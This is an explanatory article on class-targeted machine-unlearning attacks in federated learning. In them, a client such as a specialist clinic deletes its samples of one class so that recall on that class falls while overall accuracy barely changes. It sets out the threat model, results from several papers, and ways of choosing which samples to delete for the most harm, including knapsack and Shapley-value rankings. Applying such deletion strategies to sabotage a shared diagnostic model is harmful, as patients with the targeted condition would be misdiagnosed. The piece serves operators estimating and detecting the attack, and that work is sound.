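# Class-targeted unlearning attacks: deleting one class's training data to lower its accuracy, and how to detect it

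## What the attack is, and what a retraining server can see

In a class-targeted unlearning attack, a participant uses its right to have data deleted to damage a classifier. Several organisations train a model together, and one later asks the operator to delete its examples of a single class. If that organisation supplied most of the examples of that class, the retrained model may be much worse at recognising it, while overall accuracy hardly changes. The attack is hard to detect because the attacker's data are genuine and its request is valid.

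Skin-lesion diagnosis is a realistic setting for the attack. *FLamby* (2022), a collection of benchmark datasets for training across hospitals, includes 23,247 lesion images split among six participants, the largest with 12,413 images and the smallest with 439. In an invented example of a similar group, six clinics hold 20,000 images, 400 of which show a rare skin cancer. One clinic specialises in that cancer and supplied 360 of the 400, along with 4,640 images of other lesions. The trained model correctly labels 30 of the 40 images of the cancer in a 2,000-image test set. The clinic then asks the operator to delete its 360 cancer images, the operator retrains without them, and the new model labels only 10 of the 40 correctly. Accuracy on the cancer drops from 75% to 25%, but if nothing else changes, the 20 extra errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

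A clinic like this is plausible. The related attack in *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that a hospital specialising in certain diseases can hold a large share of one class. Hospitals also withdraw data for ordinary reasons. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) mentions expired consents and data corrections.

### How the shared model learns a class

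The clinics in the example use federated learning, in which data holders, called clients, train one shared model by sending updates while keeping their raw data. A client may be a hospital or a phone. The server combines the clients' updates into the shared model and carries out deletions.

Training runs in rounds. In the notation of Ding, Wu and Huang (2026), in *SCALE*, the server sends the current model parameters $\Theta$ to the clients, and each client $n$ improves them on its own data by repeating the step

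$$\Theta_{n,e+1} = \Theta_{n,e} - \eta \nabla F_n(\Theta_{n,e}),$$

where $F_n$ is the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on that client's $M_n$ samples and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client uploads the resulting parameters $\Theta_n$ and keeps its images. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of samples,

$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_n \frac{M_n}{\sum_{n'} M_{n'}}\, \Theta_n,$$

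and sends the result out for the next round.

The attack barely changes the weights in this average. The specialist clinic starts with 5,000 of 20,000 images, a weight of 25%, and still has 23.6% after the deletion. The damage comes through the loss. Weighting the clients' losses this way makes the training objective a plain average over all samples, so the rare cancer's share of it falls from 2% (400 of 20,000 samples) to 0.2% (40 of 19,640). The penalty for ignoring the cancer is now about a tenth of what it was, and the model has only 40 examples of it to learn from.

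This depends on an uneven split, in which clients hold different mixtures of classes (the papers call such data non-IID). With an even split, the same clinic would have held about 100 of the 400 cancer images, and deleting them would have left 300. The important quantity is therefore the class share, the fraction of a class's training samples that one client holds, which is 90% here. Lu and colleagues argue that a dominant share is plausible where a few institutions train together, but it is harder to imagine for one phone among thousands.

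### What the server does with a deletion request

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training samples no longer influence it. Erasing the 360 files from the clinic's disks would not do this, because the model's parameters would still reflect what it learned from them. In a deletion request, a client asks the server to unlearn specific samples, which are called the forget set.

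Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, restate the usual strict definition. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $R$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning a sample $(x,y)$ is exact if

$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{(x,y)\}) =_d R\big(D, \mathcal{A}(D), (x,y)\big),$$

where $=_d$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is random: two runs on identical data with different random seeds end in slightly different models. Retraining from scratch, which trains a new model on the data that remain, satisfies the definition by construction, and researchers judge other methods against it.

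Retraining is also slow, and in a federation it may be impossible, since clients that took part the first time may have left. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model to resemble a retrained one, without matching it exactly. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark of federated unlearning on medical images, timed eleven approximate methods on four datasets. Ten ran about 15 to 107 times faster than retraining.

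Approximate unlearning takes less compute than retraining, but it makes an attack harder to investigate, because a fall in accuracy can come from either the missing data or the procedure that removed them. When Chen and Shu removed one class of blood cells from a classifier, accuracy on the retained data was 0.640 after retraining, 0.650 after pruning the parts of the network most tied to the class, and 0.078 after gradient ascent, which pushes the model to do worse on the forget set. Gradient ascent itself caused the collapse, since retraining on the same remaining data produced nothing like it. After retraining, only the missing data and the random seed can explain a fall in accuracy, so the attack is easier to study on a server that retrains.

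Unlearning requests come at three levels. Chen and Shu's examples are a patient who withdraws consent (a sample request), a label that the hospitals retire (a class request) and a hospital that leaves (a client request). The term "class unlearning" has two meanings. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, use it for removing a class's samples from every client, as do Chen and Shu. Ding and colleagues use it when one client asks the server to forget only that client's own samples of the class.

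*Data Duplication* (2025) notes that in federated unlearning, removing a class from one client has little effect if other clients also hold it, whereas removing it from all of them leaves the model unable to classify it. A client with a dominant share of the class falls between these two cases. Romandini and colleagues expect results for a class to deteriorate when a client holding most or all of its samples leaves. If one client holds all the samples, the two meanings of class unlearning coincide. The attack is a class request in Ding and colleagues' sense, made by a client that is close to being the sole holder.

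### The attack, exactly

Class accuracy and overall accuracy define the attack's success. Class accuracy, also called recall, is the share of a class's test samples that the model labels correctly. Overall accuracy is the same share over all test samples. The target class, $c$, is the class whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower.

The attacking client holds genuine, correctly labelled samples, and they took part in training. It submits a valid deletion request for a forget set $S$ made up of all or some of its samples of class $c$. Write $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta'$ for the model retrained on $D \setminus S$. The attack succeeds if

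$$\mathrm{Acc}_c(\theta) - \mathrm{Acc}_c(\theta') \ge \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathrm{Acc}(\theta) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta')| \le \tau.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest loss of class accuracy that would matter in use. The operator has to choose it, and for a cancer it might be a few points. The other threshold, $\tau$, is the normal range of overall accuracy. A sensible way to set it is to retrain several times with different seeds and measure how much overall accuracy varies. This range differs a good deal between tasks. In Chen and Shu's retrainings after a client's departure, accuracy on the retained data varied by about 0.4 points either way on abdominal CT images and by 2.9 points on retinal scans. A one-point drop, as in the skin-cancer example, would fall outside the normal range for the CT images but within it for the retinal scans.

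Cianfarani and Cohen give the general form of such an attack. They score a requester by how much the deletions change a measure of the model's performance, and they study the requester that degrades the model as much as possible. Their measure is error over the whole data distribution, whereas a class-targeted attacker maximises error on one class while trying to keep overall error steady. They also remark that unlearning an entire class will likely hurt test accuracy much more than unlearning random samples, so the usual tests of unlearning methods, which use random forget sets, are a poor measure of this threat.

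*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates why a correct deletion can do harm. A dataset contains many circles and few stars, and the forget set has two circles and one star. After perfect removal, the model still classifies the deleted circles correctly because many circles remain. It misclassifies the deleted star because few stars remain, even though the server removed every sample in the same way.

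The same paper, by Triantafillou and colleagues, calls the removal of particular samples "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, including examples that nobody listed. This distinction helps separate the attack from the case where an operator retires a label and wants the whole class unlearned. *FedCARE* (2026), for instance, counts erasure as complete when accuracy on the forgotten class reaches 0%. In the attack, the server only untrains one client's samples, and everyone except the attacker still wants the model to recognise the class. The two operations become identical when the forget set contains every training example of the class. Published results on class unlearning need to be read with care, because they treat low accuracy on the class as success, whereas in the attack it is the harm.

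Data poisoning differs in that the attacker puts malicious data into the training set. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Some backdoors stay hidden until certain training data is deleted. In Lu and colleagues' attack, the malicious client trains on images with the trigger and a false label, and also on "camouflage" images with the trigger and the right label. The camouflage images mask the backdoor until the client has them deleted. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that deletes only clean samples, which looks closer to the class-targeted attack, but it also plants a weak malicious signal during training. A class-targeted attacker plants nothing, so there is no trigger to search for, and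 the retrained model is what honest training on the remaining data would have produced.

The attack does not fit neatly into existing classifications. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides malicious requests into "preconditioned" attacks, which need manipulated training data, and "direct" attacks, which do not. The class-targeted attack is direct by this definition. But the paper also describes direct attacks as naming data that were never in the training set, as the altered requests in *FedMUA* (2025) and *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) do, and recommends checking whether the data were in it. The 360 cancer images would pass that check because they were in the training set.

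### What each side knows

The attacker needs to know its own labels and have some reason to think it holds a large share of the class. It cannot count the other clients' samples, so it has to guess its share, though a specialist clinic in a group of six can probably guess well. It controls its own data and deletion requests. Lu and colleagues limit their attacker in much the same way. It cannot see other clients' data or local models, and it cannot control the averaging, the other clients or the test set. Cianfarani and Cohen also consider better-informed requesters. Some observe how the model changes after each deletion before choosing the next, and others know the full training set. Either kind of knowledge could make an attack more effective, but a client that submits all its samples of one class in a single request needs neither.

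The server has the global model from before and after the deletion, and normally a labelled test set, so it can compute accuracy for any class in that set. It also receives the clients' parameter updates, but never sees the raw data behind them, as Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) stress in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*. The labels of the deleted samples may be hidden too. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) treats them as private information that a curious server would have to infer by comparing parameters from before and after the deletion. Some federations combine the updates cryptographically, and then, as Romandini and colleagues point out, the server cannot inspect any single client's contribution.

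If the server sets the weights for weighted averaging, it must know how many samples each client has, so it will notice that the specialist clinic has gone from 5,000 to 4,640. It can't tell from these totals that the 360 missing samples were nine tenths of one class. Chen and Shu sensibly propose that systems estimate how hard a deletion is from the number of samples supporting a class and whether the requester is its only provider. They intend the estimate to help decide when full retraining is worthwhile. It would serve equally well as a warning of a possible attack, but a server can make it only if clients report their label counts.

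The server also cannot rely on the form of the request. Ding and colleagues' formal version includes a field for whether the deletion is at the client, class or sample level. A clinic that wants to avoid drawing attention to the class can file the same 360 images as a sample request, and the server will retrain on the same remaining data.

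## Estimating how much accuracy a class loses when a client deletes its samples

However the client words its request, the retrained model has to learn the class from the remaining samples. No published experiment appears to measure this exact attack, in which one client deletes its samples of a class and the whole federation then retrains from scratch. Researchers have mostly tested attacks with other aims. *FedMUA*, for example, describes an attack meant to change the model's answers on chosen inputs without changing its other predictions. An operator therefore has to estimate the accuracy loss from theory and from similar cases, such as when a client leaves or a class disappears from every client.

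### Why fewer samples mean lower accuracy

Deleting samples of a class makes the class rarer, and the model learns this. A classifier normally estimates the probability of each class for a given image, and the estimate depends partly on how common each class was in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class $c$ against another class $j$ for an image $x$ are

$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(j\mid x)} = \frac{n_c}{n_j}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid j)},$$

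where $n_c$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of training samples in each class, and the last fraction compares how typical the image is of each. If a client with class share $s$ deletes all its samples of $c$, only $(1-s)\,n_c$ remain. As long as these resemble the deleted ones, the odds fall by the factor $1-s$ for every image. An image that favoured $c$ by a thousand to one keeps its label even after a 90% deletion. An image that favoured $c$ by two to one loses it once $s$ passes 50%.

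The damage therefore depends on how many images of the class are borderline. A toy case gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose the images of two classes fall along a single line, each class forming a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the two centres are a distance $d$ apart. If the model puts the boundary in the best place for its training data, the class accuracy of $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{n_j}{(1-s)\,n_c}\right),$$

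where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the classes start out equal in size. With $d=2$ the two are easy to confuse, and a client with a 90% class share can push class accuracy from 84% down to 44%. With $d=4$ they are quite distinct, and the same deletion only takes it from 98% to 92%. Most of the loss comes at high class shares, because going from 90% to 95% halves the odds just as going from 0% to 50% does.

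In real image classes, deleting samples makes the class rarer and also leaves the model with fewer examples from which to learn where the class ends. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting a class from 5,000 images to 2,000 raises this error by about 58%, and cutting it from 400 to 40, as the specialist clinic did, more than triples it. The number of samples left therefore matters as well as the class share. A client with a 60% share does more harm to a class of 400 than to a class of 5,000.

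Some varieties of the class may also disappear from training. If one clinic supplied all the photographs of a cancer on dark skin and then deletes them, the other clinics' images can't replace them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, illustrate how badly a model can do on a scarce variety of a common class. They trained a model across nine clients to read digits from three datasets, one of which (USPS, scanned handwriting) supplied only about 5% of the training images. Before any deletion, the model recognised about 99% of zeros at the three clients with the largest source of handwritten digits, but only 26% to 29% at the three clients with USPS digits. The USPS images also have a lower resolution, so scarcity may not fully explain the gap.

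The share of a class's samples that a client holds can understate how much accuracy the class would lose if the client deleted them. For example, a client might hold only 10% of a class but every example of one variety within it.

### When a whole client leaves

Researchers have tested departing clients much more often than clients that delete one class. *QUICKDROP* (Dhasade, Ding and colleagues, 2024) contrasts even and uneven data splits most clearly. It proposes a fast approximate unlearning method but also reports results for full retraining. The figures below are for retraining with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

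| What the server removed | Split | Accuracy on what it removed | Accuracy on the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's data | Even | 70.81% | 71.64% |
| One client's data | Uneven | 10.48% | 73.69% |
| One class, at every client | Uneven | 0.68% | 71.48% |

With an even split, each client holds about 5% of every class, and losing one client hardly affects accuracy. With an uneven split, the retrained model did about as well on the departed client's images as random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on the other clients' images stayed above 70% throughout. When the clients restored the deleted class and trained on it again, accuracy on that class rose from 0.68% to 78.65%, which roughly indicates how much accuracy the deletion had removed.

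*Data Duplication* argues, without an experiment, that deleting a class at one client does little harm. The even-split result in the table supports this claim, but the uneven-split result shows that removing a single client can do almost as much damage as removing a class everywhere.

How large a class share did that client have? Dhasade and colleagues don't report it, but the way they split the data gives a clue. Like most papers in this area, they used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions that add up to one. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the proportions are, and at their value of 0.1 a client typically gets a lot of a few classes and little of the rest. If the experimenter draws each class's proportions across $K$ clients, a randomly chosen image belongs to a client whose share of that class averages

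$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+K\alpha}.$$

That share is about 37% with 20 clients and 55% with 10. In the two-class formula, removing a client with a 37% share would lower a class's accuracy from 71% to roughly 55%. Lowering it to 10% would require removing a client with a share of about 86%.

So either the departing client held nearly all the samples of its main classes, or federated training adds some damage. The second is plausible because, during local steps, clients that lack a class learn only to give it low scores. If few remaining clients have samples of the class to counteract this, the averaged model may stop predicting the class sooner than its share of the data would suggest.

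*FedCARE* seems at first to contradict this result. It also used CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$, but with 10 clients and a larger network. After one client left and the rest retrained, accuracy was 78.63% on the classes the client had held and 81.62% on the others, a gap of only three points. The gap was 1.2 points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 6.0 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and 6.7 on SVHN (house numbers). The paper gives no figures from before the client left, so part of each gap may exist because some classes are harder than others.

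The two papers probably disagree largely because they measured different things. *QUICKDROP* measures accuracy on the departed client's own images, so the classes with the most images in that client's data count the most. *FedCARE* measures accuracy on all test images of every class the client held, even if it held only a handful of images from that class. The published accuracies for CIFAR-10 are consistent only if those classes make up about 42% of the test set, or roughly four of the ten classes. If three of the four were as accurate as the classes the client never held, the fourth would have an accuracy of about 70%, some 12 points below the rest, and an average over four classes can easily hide a loss of that size. *FedCARE* charts the individual classes for this departure, but its tables give only the averages.

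In the same paper's other retraining results on the uneven CIFAR-10 split, larger deletion requests did more damage. Accuracy on the affected classes was 80.79% when one client deleted a random tenth of its samples, 78.63% when a whole client left, and 0% when all ten clients deleted class 6. In that last case, accuracy on the other nine classes was 83.96%, so checking only those classes would not have revealed the loss.

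Chen and Shu report accuracy before and after one of 20 clients left, using medical images and the same value of $\alpha$. Accuracy on the departing client's data fell from 23.3% to 9.2% for retinal scans, from 48.5% to 40.7% for blood cells, from 14.8% to 8.1% for abdominal CT, and from 5.4% to 2.3% for colon tissue. Accuracy on the remaining data fell by at most 3.8 points, and rose slightly for CT.

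They explain the colon result by saying that other clients covered the departing client's classes. That doesn't fit well with a starting accuracy of 5.4%. If others had covered those classes well, accuracy should have been high both before and after the deletion, as in the even split of CIFAR-10. It seems more likely that the model had hardly learned those classes. A deletion can't take away accuracy that a class never had, so the classes most at risk are those that the model recognises well only because of one client.

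In the most uneven split, each client holds a single class that no other client has. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary further training on the remaining data was enough alone to unlearn the departed client's data. With a nearly even split ($\alpha = 10$), accuracy on the departed client's data stayed high after the same training.

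### When one client deletes one class

The image-recognition experiments of Huang and colleagues come closest to the attack. The clients share the same labels, but some have CIFAR photographs and others have higher-resolution photographs from ImageNet. Client 1 deletes all its samples of class 0 and retrains. The other clients keep their existing models, and the server averages the results. The table also includes Huang and colleagues' digit task.

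| Task | Class 0 at client 1, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 clients | 98.95% → 97.90% | 94.09% → 95.70% |
| 9 kinds of object, 10 clients | 94.33% → 82.77% | 90.88% → 88.46% |
| 65 kinds of object, 10 clients | 62.86% → 45.71% | 69.46% → 72.99% |

The nine-object result looks a lot like a class-targeted attack. Class 0 lost 11.6 points of accuracy at client 1, while no other class there moved by more than 3.2. It also lost between 6 and 26 points at each of the other nine clients, none of which had deleted anything. Huang and colleagues wanted the model to forget the class at client 1, so they count its remaining 82.77% accuracy there as a failure.

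The paper doesn't state client 1's share of class 0, but it can be roughly estimated from the reported accuracies. The accuracies at the five clients with CIFAR photographs are consistent with test sets of 441, 18, 185, 185 and 171 images of class 0, which add up to exactly 1,000, the number of test images CIFAR-10 has for each class. If the training images followed the same split, client 1 held about 44% of the CIFAR images of class 0, and a smaller share of the class once the ImageNet photographs are included. This makes the result a rare data point for a client that holds a large share of a class but far from all of it.

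The 65-object result is much weaker evidence, even though the drop looks bigger. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 35 images, so a fall of 17 points would mean six more mistakes. At two other clients, accuracy on class 0 rose from 60% to 73% and from 33% to 67%, which is probably noise from even smaller test sets.

None of these results come from full retraining, so they could understate or overstate the loss. The other clients' models still carry some influence from the deleted samples, which would make the measured loss too small. But client 1 also trains for a while on data with no examples of class 0, so its model may forget the class faster than a federation retraining together would. The 11.6-point drop suggests that a class can lose this much accuracy, but it is not a prediction for a server that retrains from scratch.

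### Compared with deleting at random

Cianfarani and Cohen expected that deleting a class would lower accuracy more than deleting the same number of samples at random, and experiments support this. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested both kinds of deletion with ten clients that exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server. Every client deleted a random 10% of its samples in one experiment and all of class 0, also about a tenth of the data, in another. With the data split evenly among clients connected in a ring, overall accuracy after retraining was as follows.

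| Dataset | Random tenth deleted | Class 0 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.99% | 54.67% |
| MNIST | 86.34% | 77.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.24% | 77.88% |

With an uneven split ($\alpha = 0.3$), the differences were nearly the same, at 3.6, 8.5 and 6.2 points. The paper has no class-by-class figures, but zeros are about a tenth of the MNIST test images, so an overall loss of 8.6 points is about what one would expect if the model went from recognising most zeros to recognising none.

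Wu and colleagues also tested their own approximate method, which is mathematically guaranteed, under certain assumptions, to produce a model that is hard to tell apart from a retrained one. On MNIST it scored 84.01% after removing class 0, six points above retraining. The gap more likely arose because the model could still recognise some zeros, although they present it as better performance. An incomplete unlearning method might therefore weaken the attack by not fully doing what the client asked.

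In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) tested larger random deletions. They trained models centrally on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AFHQ (animal faces in three classes), deleted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training samples at random, and retrained. Accuracy hardly changed, even at 30%.

Random deletion helps separate the causes of the loss because it takes about the same fraction from every class. No class becomes rarer relative to the others, and a variety within a class is unlikely to vanish unless it was tiny. The main remaining possible cause of harm is the smaller number of examples. For CIFAR-10, going from 5,000 images per class to 3,500 evidently did very little harm. So when a class still has thousands of samples after an attack, rarity and lost varieties are the bigger worries. However, the CIFAR-10 and AFHQ networks were pretrained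 on other images, which makes them less dependent on the number of examples. A federation that trains from scratch may be more sensitive.

Jasiorski and colleagues also tried deleting 25 images from a single class. Overall accuracy after retraining went from 91.51% to 90.97% on CIFAR-10 (deer), from 99.02% to 98.87% on MNIST (sevens), and from 99.33% to 99.40% on AFHQ (wildlife). These results are weak evidence about the attack, partly because so few images were deleted. The training set had about 3,500 deer images, so 25 is only 0.7% of the class. They also left out recall because it tracked overall accuracy on balanced datasets, but the two should diverge when the deletion targets one class. In a variant, they deleted the 25 images with the worst model outputs, which lowered the retrained MNIST model's accuracy only to 98.72%.

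Removing the same 25 deer images with approximate methods lowered accuracy much more. Over five runs, CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged 80% after one such method and 62% after another, with a standard deviation of 28 points for the second. Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning is very resistant to a "blind" adversary, who doesn't know the training set, and that its resistance to better-informed adversaries is hard to assess. A class-targeted attacker knows its own samples and their labels, so it isn't blind.

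### Why sharding makes it worse

The random deletions had a different effect on SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation. The operator divides the training data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on how to classify each image. Each model learns its shard in stages, called slices, and the operator saves a copy of the model after every stage. When someone deletes a sample, the operator retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last copy saved before the model trained on that sample.

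Jasiorski and colleagues tested a version with three shards of five slices each. Before any deletion, its accuracy was within 0.7 points of an ordinary model's on all three datasets. As the deletions grew from 5% to 30%, its accuracy declined steadily while the fully retrained model's stayed level, probably because each of the three models was trained on only a third of the data. For CIFAR-10, that means about 1,667 images per class at the start and 1,167 after the largest deletion.

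A class-targeted deletion should lower SISA's accuracy on the class even more, though nobody seems to have tested one made by a single client. If the six clinics had used three shards, each model would have had about 13 of the 40 cancer images left after the specialist's request. If just two of the three models stopped predicting the cancer, the majority vote would miss it.

Some results from federated learning support this. *FedCARE* compared full retraining with FedSE, a method that divides the clients themselves into shards. After one client left, FedSE scored lower than full retraining on all four datasets, each time with a wider gap for the classes that client had held. The gap was 20 points for those classes and 15 for the others on CIFAR-10, and 22 and 10 on MNIST. Some of the gap comes from sharding itself, but the comparison doesn't show how much because it leaves out FedSE's scores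 from before the client left.

An operator can also arrange the shards by class. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) puts each CIFAR-10 class into a single shard, so that deleting a class affects only one model. With two shards, three slices and an extra network that chooses a model for each image, accuracy fell from 73.12% to 70.12% after a class was removed, while an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 81.67% to 75.78%. Retraining took 17 seconds instead of 70. This design limits the damage to other classes and saves time, but it doesn't protect the class under attack. After "dog" was removed, neither system labelled any image as a dog.

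### A worked example

The table assumes ten classes of 5,000 training images each, as in CIFAR-10. One client holds 10%, 60% or 100% of one class and deletes its whole share. The last two columns apply the two-class formula, with $d=2$ for a class that is easy to confuse with its neighbour and $d=4$ for a distinctive one.

| Class share | Images left | Part of all training data | Calculated accuracy, confusable class | Calculated accuracy, distinctive class |
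|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 5,000 | 10.0% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 9.1% | 83% | 98% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 4.3% | 71% | 96% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a client deletes 10% of a class's samples, the accuracy loss should be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs. The even-split result of Dhasade and colleagues and the random deletions of Jasiorski and colleagues both support this. The loss could be larger if the client's 10% includes every sample of some variety within the class. If that variety makes up 8% of the class's test images, the class could lose up to 8 additional percentage points of accuracy.

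The 60% case is the hardest to predict because no experiment matches it. The formula gives an estimated loss of 2 to 13 points from rarity alone. Huang and colleagues found a loss of 11.6 points at what was probably a smaller class share, so the upper half of that range seems realistic for photographs. A loss of 5 to 15 points is a reasonable guess, but it could be much larger if one or two clients hold the remaining 2,000 images, given how far accuracy fell in the uneven split of Dhasade and colleagues.

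When the deleted samples make up 100% of the class, there is no real uncertainty, because the request amounts to deleting the class at every client. Retraining after such deletions left class accuracy between 0% and 1% in Dhasade and colleagues' experiments with 10, 20 and 100 clients, and in *FedCARE*'s experiments with both even and uneven splits.

An operator can get a better estimate by testing the deletion on its own system. It can ask the clients to leave out a random 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% of a class, retrain each time, and plot class accuracy against the number of samples left. The curve shows the effect of the class becoming rarer and having fewer examples, but not the effect of losing whole varieties of the class, because a random deletion tends to leave some of each. To measure that, the operator has to leave out one client's samples of the class at a time, starting with the clients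 that hold the most. Every point requires a full retraining, and ideally several with different seeds, so it makes sense to begin with the classes where a mistake would matter most.

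## Estimating the harm when only part of the class is deleted

A client may delete only some of its samples of the target class, either to keep the rest or to make the request too small to attract attention. The damage then depends on which samples it deletes as well as how many. Random deletion usually leaves some images of every kind in the class, so a client that deletes every image of one kind can do more harm with fewer deletions.

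### A model with subgroups

Cianfarani and Cohen study this choice in a simple setting. The data fall into subgroups, and all samples in a subgroup are identical and share one of two labels. Each subgroup's label is chosen at random, so knowing one does not help predict another. The best possible learner memorises the label of every subgroup in its training data and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. It needs only one remaining copy to label a subgroup correctly, so retraining after a deletion changes nothing until the last copy is gone.

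Let subgroup $i$ make up a fraction $p_i$ of the cases the model will meet, with $n_i$ copies in the training data, of which the requester deletes $u_i$. Retraining then raises the model's error by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{1}[u_i = n_i > 0],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the requester may delete at most $k$ samples. Choosing them is a knapsack problem, which means picking the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a fixed capacity. Each subgroup is an item with weight $n_i$ and value $p_i$, and the capacity is $k$. Deleting half a subgroup adds no value, so picking the best samples one at a time may not work. No known fast method solves every knapsack problem, but with only a few subgroups it is easy to try all the combinations.

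Replacing $p_i$ with the subgroup's share of the class's test images gives an estimate for class accuracy instead. Take a class with 600 training samples in subgroups of 500, 60 and 40, and test images in the same proportions. Deleting the two small subgroups removes 100 samples, a sixth of the class. If the model then picks at random between two labels for the test images from those subgroups, it gets half of them wrong, and class accuracy falls by about 8.3 points. Deleting 100 samples from the large subgroup leaves 400 copies and doesn't lower accuracy.

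| Most samples the client may delete | Best choice | Loss of class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Nothing helps | 0 points |
| 40 | The subgroup of 40 | 3.3 points |
| 60 | The subgroup of 60 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | Both small subgroups | 8.3 points |
| 499 | Both small subgroups | 8.3 points |
| 500 | The subgroup of 500 | 41.7 points |

In this example, small subgroups are attractive targets only because the client can delete them completely. Deleting them lowers accuracy no more per sample than deleting the large one. Each deletion does more harm when the subgroup is rarer in training than in use. If the subgroup of 40 made up 20% of the test images, deleting it would lower accuracy by 10 points.

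### Where real networks differ

A network usually assigns an unfamiliar kind of image to the class it most resembles. If the missing subgroup looks like the rest of its class, the network may still label it correctly. If it looks more like another class, the network may get nearly all of it wrong. In the example, the accuracy loss could then reach 16.7 points, compared with 15 points if the network guessed at random among ten labels.

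*Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) includes such a test on CIFAR-20, which groups the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into 20 classes of five. Lamps share a class with other household devices, such as telephones and televisions. After retraining without any lamps, accuracy on lamps fell from 74.22% to 11.31%. Random guessing among 20 labels would get 5% right, so training on the other devices helped the network recognize lamps only a little. Lamps are a fifth of their class, so the class lost about 12.6 points if accuracy on the other four devices held steady. Overall accuracy fell from 85.21% to 84.40%.

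In practice, deleting part of a subgroup also lowers the class's accuracy, because it makes the class rarer. According to the two-class formula used earlier for class share, cutting a class from 600 samples to 500 lowers its accuracy by about 2.3 points if the class is easy to confuse with its neighbour and 0.3 if it is distinctive. The subgroup model is also inaccurate when the whole class is deleted. It predicts 50% accuracy from guessing, whereas real networks stop predicting the class and score close to zero on it.

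### Ranking samples by their value

Real photographs don't come sorted into subgroups of identical copies, so an attacker can't simply solve the knapsack problem. Cianfarani and Cohen tried ranking images by their Shapley value instead. This is a measure from game theory of how much each participant contributes to a joint result. For sample $j$ in a training set $D$ of $n$ samples, it is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \frac{h(S\cup\{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

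where $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on the set $S$. The numerator is the accuracy gained by adding sample $j$ to $S$. The formula averages this gain over all possible sets, giving each size of set equal weight. An exact calculation would mean training a model on every possible subset. Cianfarani and Cohen therefore used an approximation based on a simpler classifier, which labels each image according to its ten nearest neighbours among the training images.

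A Shapley ranking can miss the best choice even when the values are exact. In the subgroup model, the copies in a subgroup share its value equally, so each is worth $p_i/(2n_i)$. Cianfarani and Cohen give an example with three samples and a budget of one deletion. Subgroup $a$ has one copy and makes up a third of cases, while subgroup $b$ has two copies and makes up two thirds. All three samples have a Shapley value of 1/6. Deleting the one from $a$ raises the error by 1/6, but deleting one from $b$ does not change it. In the class of 600, every sample also has the same value, so the ranking is no better than picking at random.

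Recalculating the values during deletion can help. When a subgroup loses a copy, its value is split among fewer samples, so the remaining copies move up the ranking. A requester that keeps updating the ranking will therefore tend to delete all of one subgroup before starting on another.

In their main experiment, Cianfarani and Cohen trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch each time, and averaged four trials. Accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% with random deletions, to 81.6% with deletions in order of Shapley value, and to 62.7% when they recalculated the ranking after each batch.

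Cianfarani and Cohen report overall accuracy but not the accuracy of each class, so the drop to 62.7% could mean that accuracy collapsed on a few classes or fell on all ten.

Each class had about 2,500 training images, so an attacker could delete three whole classes with about 7,500 deletions. If accuracy on the other seven stayed at 88%, overall accuracy would be about 62%. By this rough estimate, deleting whole classes would do about as much damage as deleting images by the most sophisticated ranking, with fewer deletions and without calculating each image's value.

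### The choice matters more with some unlearning methods

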